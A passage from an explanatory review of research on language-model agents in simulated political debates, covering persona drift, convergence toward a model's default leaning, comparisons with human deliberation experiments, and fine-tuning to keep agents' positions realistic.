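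Another experiment, by Jang and colleagues, suggests why an agent's own words matter so much. They gave agents an argument against their current position and varied the label that named its supposed source. When the label named the agent itself, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides, depending on the model. Agents switched less often when the label named another participant than when there was no label.

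On six of seven questions, GPT-6 Sol's groups ended close together whether they began unanimous for one side, evenly split or unanimous for the other. They ended on the side that most personas had chosen when surveyed alone. This resembles the pull toward a fixed point that Brockers and colleagues call topic bias, but the point need not be the model's own answer. When asked whether climate policy should put adaptation or renewable energy first, 97% of the personas chose adaptation, compared with 1% of the answers GPT-6 Sol gave without a persona. On such a question, agents that follow the majority of personas move away from the model's default leaning.

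These personas described a person's life but did not specify a view on the question. When Jang and colleagues added one line restating an agent's starting position, agents shifted much less in all six models. The characters in the 2024 study already had their positions written into their stories, so their drift is harder to attribute to weak commitment. Having strongly committed partisans produce monologues with no outside input would show whether they can also drift without an opponent.

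### Whether personas fade

Personas can weaken even in conversations that involve no political opponent. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four recent models play a student with ADHD who describes a school day to a friend. Every four turns, four models rated how strongly the student's symptoms showed. Over 28 turns, the characters lost some of their assigned behaviour. Repeating the whole persona during the conversation slowed this loss by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Instructions tailored to whichever behaviour had weakened slowed it by 87%, but no method stopped the loss completely.

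Leins and colleagues review two proposed causes of drift. As a transcript grows, the model's attention to the opening instructions may fall, so that they have less effect on each new word. Models also learn in training to give agreeable replies, which may make characters who are meant to be difficult less so.

A growing transcript doesn't explain the 2024 debates well, because most movement came in the first round, after each agent had produced fewer than 50 words. The models' tendency to be agreeable fits that timing better. It could also explain why Claude Opus 5's partisans kept their sides until they had to discuss the issue, but it doesn't predict the rightward movement that El and colleagues found.

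The wording of a persona also affects how extreme an agent's starting position is, and so how far it can moderate. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) compared detailed partisan personas with versions stripped of political statements, before any agents interacted. Agents with the detailed personas assigned every positive trait to their own party and every negative trait to the other. Removing the political statements reduced the hostility between parties. A "passionate" partisan may therefore start from an exaggerated position, and some later moderation may undo that exaggeration. This wouldn't by itself explain why one party moves further than the other.

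### The leanings of newer models

Agents that drift toward a model's default leaning would still move left in many newer models, though the evidence varies with the test. Elbouanani and colleagues found that their Qwen and Llama models accepted arguments for progressive positions in 68.4% of final replies and arguments for conservative positions in 26.7%. The models accepted arguments for conservative positions 37.0% of the time when the user was left-leaning and 10.8% of the time when the user was on the radical right.

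The Qwen communities in *Physics of Agents* moved right, although receptiveness of this kind should move a mixed group left. The receptiveness study used a different version of Qwen and gave its models no personas, whereas every member of the communities had one. A model may react differently to a left-wing argument when it is playing a conservative.

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as the minimum wage and police surveillance. Three models scored the values in each reply. Two of them, Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also under test and so helped to grade their own replies. The researchers combined the scores on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.2, averaged between about 25 and 39. A deliberately balanced reply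 scored 15.5 rather than 0, so the raw averages overstate the lean to the left.

Grok 4.1 was the exception, but Khetan and Khetan give three different averages for it (−22.7, −17.84 and −7.81). They report that the last average is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Grok's scores varied widely between scenarios. Grok clearly leaned less to the left than the other models, but whether it leaned right is uncertain.

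Each scenario had four stages, with increasing pressure to take a stand. Across the eight models, the average score rose by only 0.61 points from the first stage to the last. The models became firmer in their positions without changing direction much, which suggests that pressure alone doesn't produce drift when a model has not been given a partisan persona.

### Direction, spread and loss of side

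The studies appear to disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Testing for the 2024 effect requires measuring both the direction in which the debaters' views move and the view the model expresses without a partisan persona.

| Study | Direction of movement | Spread of opinions | Change of side | Comparison with default leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Toward the Default agent | Gap between parties usually narrowed | Not the main measure | Yes |
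| Bandaru and colleagues | Republicans mostly toward Democrats | Varied by topic and model | Not the main measure | Yes, through a neutral agent |
| El and colleagues | Right in three of four models | Consensus became more common | Measured for whole communities | No |
| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | Not the main measure | Strongly dependent on the model | 0% to 40% of committed agents lost their side | No |
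| Jang and colleagues | Toward the side most personas preferred | Even splits usually became clear majorities | 35% to 50% on GPT-6 Sol | Persona-free answers collected before the debates |

Bandaru and colleagues offer the most direct support for the 2024 finding, but they used small or older models and told their neutral agent to listen to both sides. The tests of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that some much newer models still abandon assigned positions during discussion, but they don't establish that those models pull simulated partisans toward the models' own political views.

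## Comparison with human groups and the consequences for social simulation

Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that their agents depart from "well-established human social behaviors", partly because simulated Republicans became more moderate after talking among themselves. They held no debates between people, so they rely on research by others, mainly a British experiment in which like-minded groups moved apart. Some other human studies have found little or no polarization.

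### British partisans on Zoom

Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, recruited 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England through Facebook advertisements. In late 2021 they joined a video call and watched a five-minute film about the Conservative government's "New Plan for Immigration", which tightened the rules for asylum seekers. Most of the participants then discussed the plan for 30 minutes in groups of six to eight. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups from one party or groups split equally between the two, and didn't tell them which kind they were in. Facilitators stepped in only to keep the conversation going.

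Participants rated the plan from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion. Conservatives began at 7.8 on average and Labour supporters at 2.2. Compared with their counterparts in mixed groups, Conservatives in like-minded groups moved 0.54 points further in favour of the plan, and Labour supporters in like-minded groups moved 0.65 points further against it. Like-minded discussion therefore left the parties about 1.2 points further apart than mixed discussion did.

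That result compares two kinds of group, so it could arise if the mixed groups moderated and the like-minded groups did not change. But the like-minded groups probably did become more extreme, judging by a small number of participants who watched the film but skipped the discussion. Their changes differed from those in the mixed groups by only −0.15 points for Conservatives and +0.24 for Labour supporters, and neither difference was statistically significant.

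Hobolt and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt toward each party on a 100-point scale and measured the gap between their ratings. The gap grew by about 2 points in like-minded groups and shrank by about 3 in mixed groups, so more than half of the difference between the two kinds of group came from mixed groups becoming less hostile.

The experiment covers one issue in one country, and its participants were better educated and more interested in politics than most partisans. Hobolt and colleagues also call earlier evidence on whether like-minded groups polarize over policy "not clear-cut".

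### When like-minded people don't polarize

Some of the contrary evidence comes from Finland. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, surveyed people in the Turku region about immigration, excluded those near the middle of the scale, and brought 207 of the rest together for a day in 2012. Participants heard a factual briefing and then talked for about four hours, including lunch, in groups of roughly eight. A moderator read out rules about respecting other opinions and justifying their own. Another 369 people only filled in the surveys.

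Scores run from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour).

| Initial view and type of group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against, like-minded group | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 |
| Against, mixed group | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 |
| Against, surveys only | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 |
| In favour, like-minded group | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 |
| In favour, mixed group | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 |
| In favour, surveys only | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 |

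Opponents of immigration became more accepting of it even when they talked only to one another. But those who filled in the surveys without discussion moved almost as far. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the surveys made people think about the issue. Selection may also have contributed, because people chosen for a fairly extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the next time. Subtracting the change in the surveys-only group leaves like-minded opponents only 0.17 points more moderate and like-minded supporters 0.80 points more supportive. This subtraction is rough because the groups began at different scores, but with it the Finnish result looks more like a shift toward accepting immigration than a reversal of the echo chamber effect.

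The same subtraction gives a shift in that direction for all four kinds of discussion group. In mixed groups, opponents moved a long way while supporters hardly moved. This closely resembles the simulated 2024 debates in which Republicans conceded far more than Democrats, so people can evidently drift too. The sample may have contributed to the shift, because the strongest opponents of immigration were the most likely to stay away on the day.

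Americans in politically mixed groups have also moved closer together. Hobolt and colleagues describe "America in One Room", a field experiment that Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn reported in 2021. A representative sample of voters discussed five major issues, and both their policy differences and their hostility toward the other party declined. Every group was mixed, so the experiment doesn't show how the views of like-minded groups would have changed.

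The broadest evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, which are organized discussions designed to make citizens weigh the arguments on an issue. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) analysed 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue from 21 of these events. They found no routine or strong tendency for groups to converge or to become more extreme. The slight tendencies they did find were toward convergence and moderation.

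### How much of the contrast survives

A simulation is therefore not unrealistic just because a like-minded group becomes more moderate, or because one side of a debate shifts its views much more than the other. How human groups behave depends on the setting. Like-minded people often don't polarize when organizers give them balanced information and rules, but the British groups, which were mostly left to talk, did.

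The simulated debates of 2024 had no moderator, briefing or rules of respect, so the British experiment is the closer match. But Taubenfeld and colleagues compared agents with their own starting scores, while Hobolt and colleagues compared like-minded groups with mixed ones for their policy result. Simulated Republicans could therefore moderate in both kinds of debate and still reproduce the British contrast, as long as they moderated less among themselves. The simulated agents also debated in groups of two or three instead of six to eight, and were asked how serious a problem was instead of whether they supported a plan.

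The reason the agents' attitudes shift is harder to reconcile with human behaviour. Retraining the underlying model changed the attitudes of Republican and Democratic characters together. People in a discussion may share social norms, which could explain the Finnish shift, but their opinions don't all come from a single source that a researcher can replace. The claim that the agents behave unlike humans is therefore fairly strong when it concerns why they move, but testing whether like-minded groups of agents and humans move in different directions requires a matched human experiment, which nobody had run as of 2024.

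### Copies of real participants

The DEBATE benchmark provides a matched comparison for convergence, but not for drift. Chuang and colleagues recorded discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, on 107 topics that ranged from euthanasia to astrology. Each participant privately rated a statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and explained the rating. Participants then met the other three members of their group, one per round. In each round, both partners wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone privately rated the statement again.

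The researchers built an agent to copy each participant. Each agent received the person's demographic details, initial rating and explanation, and first public post. The agents then wrote all later posts and chat messages themselves, so an early departure from the human conversation could affect everything that followed.

Chuang and colleagues measure convergence by subtracting the standard deviation of a group's four scores at the start from the standard deviation at the end. A negative result means the group came closer together. If four people begin at 1, 2, 5 and 6 and finish at 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation falls from 2.06 to 1.12, a change of −0.94. If they begin at 1, 2, 4 and 5 and finish at 2, 3, 5 and 6, the change is 0 because everyone has moved one point in the same direction.

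The table shows the average change in groups that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

| | Private ratings | Public posts |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on human discussions | −0.06 | −0.11 |

In private ratings, the unmodified agents converged more than three times as much as the people they copied. The public result is weaker because the margins, ±0.17 for people and ±0.14 for Llama, are both wider than the gap between their averages. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Mistral also came closer to the human pattern, including on topics absent from their training, which makes it less likely that the Llama result is a fluke.

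One participant thought mainstream news organizations were doing a bad job and still thought so at the end. The unmodified agent simulating this person announced "a change of heart" and moved from 1 to 6, the far end of the scale. The fine-tuned agent stayed at 1.

Chuang and colleagues link the agents' excess convergence to how strongly they respond to partners. They compared each participant's change of opinion with the distance between that participant's starting view and the first partner's. People tended to move toward their partner, and the unmodified agents did so more strongly than people did. Fine-tuning brought the agents' response closer to the human level.

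In terms of the earlier equation, this looks like an excessive value of *a*, the influence of the other speaker. But a pull toward the model's own view could produce some of the same pattern. An agent that starts at 1 can't have a partner with a lower score, so when it moves toward the middle of the scale, it usually also moves toward its partner. The comparison doesn't separate the two influences, and it gives no information about political direction.

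Language models aren't the only models that show excess convergence. Chuang and colleagues also fitted the DeGroot model, a classic equation in which each person adopts a weighted average of other people's opinions. Its public opinions converged by −0.37, about twice as much as Llama's.

### What a drifting simulation would distort

Agents that converge too readily will make conversations across party lines look more effective at reducing polarization than they are. Similarly, if like-minded agents moderate among themselves, simulations will make like-minded online communities look less likely to breed extremism than the British evidence suggests.

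A simulated group can also appear to reach a considered judgement when the exchange of arguments had little effect on it, as Jang and colleagues showed with their sealed monologues. A government that used such a simulation to preview a citizens' assembly might mistake the model's response to its own writing for the result of deliberation. Forecasts of public opinion could also be misleading, because the final average may depend on which company's model the researcher chose.

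Comparisons between two conditions can be more robust. In the earlier invented example with a pull toward a default of 8, the Republican moves 1.5 points in the first round when paired with another Republican and 2.1 points when paired with the Democrat. The difference is 0.6 points, the same as it would be without the pull. The simulation correctly estimates how much more the Republican moves when paired with the Democrat, but it wrongly shows like-minded Republicans moderating by 1.5 points.

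The cancellation is exact only in the first round. By the second, the two Republicans are at different distances from the default, so it pulls them by different amounts. The cancellation also fails if the strength of the pull depends on who is present, or if agents reach the end of the scale.

Some uses of simulated debates don't require the agents' final opinions to be realistic. A researcher can use the debates to test the software for an experiment, find confusing survey questions or collect arguments that participants might raise. Drift does little harm in these cases, although agents that soon agree may leave out objections that people would persist in. Drift is also not a defect when researchers are studying the agents themselves. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, point out that language-model agents already operate accounts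 on social platforms, where their collective behavior matters whether or not it resembles that of people.

### The dispute over simulation as a method

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) argues that simulations can already serve pilot and exploratory studies. It treats the known weaknesses, including bias and excessive agreeableness, as tractable, and suggests addressing them with richer prompts and fine-tuning on social science data. The DEBATE results give this position some support, since training on human discussions removed most of the excess convergence in Llama's private ratings.

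A critic can reply that even a pilot study influences later research. A researcher who sees simulated extremists moderate one another's views may drop a study of echo chambers that would have found a real effect in people. This objection is weaker when the pilot only checks procedures, or when the researcher will go on to study human participants whatever the pilot finds.

Taubenfeld and colleagues warn that simulations run on different models could produce vastly different pictures of supposedly authentic human behaviour, and that anyone interpreting large simulations of society should treat this as a major limitation. Defenders of such simulations can answer that the warning extrapolates from debates between two or three agents on models that are now old. Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that larger simulations, in which agents meet many others over long periods, have yet to be studied.

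That answer weakens the prediction about large simulations but doesn't show that they are sound. Newer models still fail to hold assigned positions in some tests, and making a group larger doesn't average away a bias that all its members share. Researchers therefore need to show that a given simulation matches people on the outcome in question. Still, drift in political debates doesn't establish that every simulated survey or market is worthless.

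### Several models, controls and human data

Running the same simulation on several language models can show which results depend on the choice of model. Cau and colleagues had agents debate whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. One agent tried to persuade another, which then accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and moved its opinion at most one step on a seven-point scale. The researchers varied how often agents had neighbours who shared their opinion, ran each set-up ten times and repeated the work on two models. Opinions evolved differently on the two models under comparable network conditions, even though the topic has no obvious partisan side.

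Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but models can also agree because they share a bias. Most of the models in the PoliticsBench tests leaned left, so several could drift the same way, and averaging their results would preserve the shared error.

A control without discussion shows how much of the movement depends on other speakers. Such a control is useful in studies of people too. In the Finnish experiment, most of the apparent moderation among like-minded opponents of immigration also appeared in the group that only answered surveys. Studies of agents should include one control that repeats the questions and another in which each agent writes arguments alone, because the two have given very different results. These controls help locate the problem but don't correct it. Subtracting the control's movement from the debate's would correct it only if the effects of the control task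 and the discussion add together, which nobody has established.

Comparing simulations with human data is the most direct remedy, if the comparison measures the outcome the researcher cares about. A simulation could match DEBATE's human groups on convergence and still drift left on every topic. To validate a simulated echo chamber, a researcher would need to compare agents with people in both like-minded and mixed groups, and record which way opinions move as well as how spread out they are.

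### Party agents trained to stay loyal

Taubenfeld and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to keep a persona's views fixed. They say that fine-tuned agents can hold a viewpoint consistently, unlike agents defined only by a prompt. But in their debates, the agents for both parties ran on the same fine-tuned model.

In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, giving each party its own version of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each version went through next-word training and then preference training, which favoured answers drawn from the party's manifesto over neutral or opposing ones. During the talks, the software also looked up relevant manifesto passages and added them to the prompt. For each of 22 policy areas, an agent based on N-VA, the largest party, acted as broker and drafted an agreement over four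 rounds.

Across three runs, 9.9% of the provisions in the simulated agreements appeared in the real agreement, 35.9% appeared in part and 54.2% were absent. Many of the absent provisions contained invented budgets, deadlines or institutions. Provisions that the researchers could trace to a manifesto were more likely to match the real agreement than those they couldn't.

This check against human data is limited. Another language model, Qwen3.6 27B, did the matching, and the researchers leave to future work both validation of the matching by human experts and any comparison with agents that have only a prompt. Without that comparison, the study can't show that fine-tuning kept the agents more loyal, or that a model without fine-tuning would have matched fewer provisions. The study also doesn't track attitude scores during the talks, so it doesn't measure drift.

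In a preliminary observation by Van Mulders and colleagues, an untrained model acting as the broker favoured moderate parties, even when given information about each party's bargaining power. A broker trained on the manifesto of N-VA, the largest party, better reflected those power differences. This could mean that training overcame a default preference for moderation, or that the broker favoured the party it was trained to speak for.

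### Changing an agent's mind as a person would

Fixed positions may work for simulating party negotiators, who answer to a manifesto, but they work less well for simulating citizens. In the Finnish experiment, 27 of the 86 opponents of immigration had moved to the other side of the scale by the end of the day, and a simulation with agents trained never to concede would not have reproduced any of these shifts.

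The second aim of fine-tuning is to make agents change their minds about as often as people do, and for similar reasons. The training in DEBATE comes closer to this, because Chuang and colleagues trained models to predict what a participant wrote next, and the examples included people who conceded as well as people who didn't. The fine-tuned Llama agents also moved between points on the rating scale in a more human pattern. On a measure of distance from the human pattern, where 0 is a perfect match, they scored 0.36 for private ratings, compared with 0.88 before training.

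A group's average convergence does not distinguish between the two aims. Agents that never changed their private ratings would count as an improvement by this measure, because their change in spread would be 0, which is closer to the human −0.10 than the unmodified Llama's −0.34 is. Chuang and colleagues therefore also compare each agent's change of opinion with that of the person it copies. Fine-tuning reduced the differences between them too, but the agents still revised their beliefs differently from people, and they did worse when continuing from their own earlier messages than when given the humans' actual messages.
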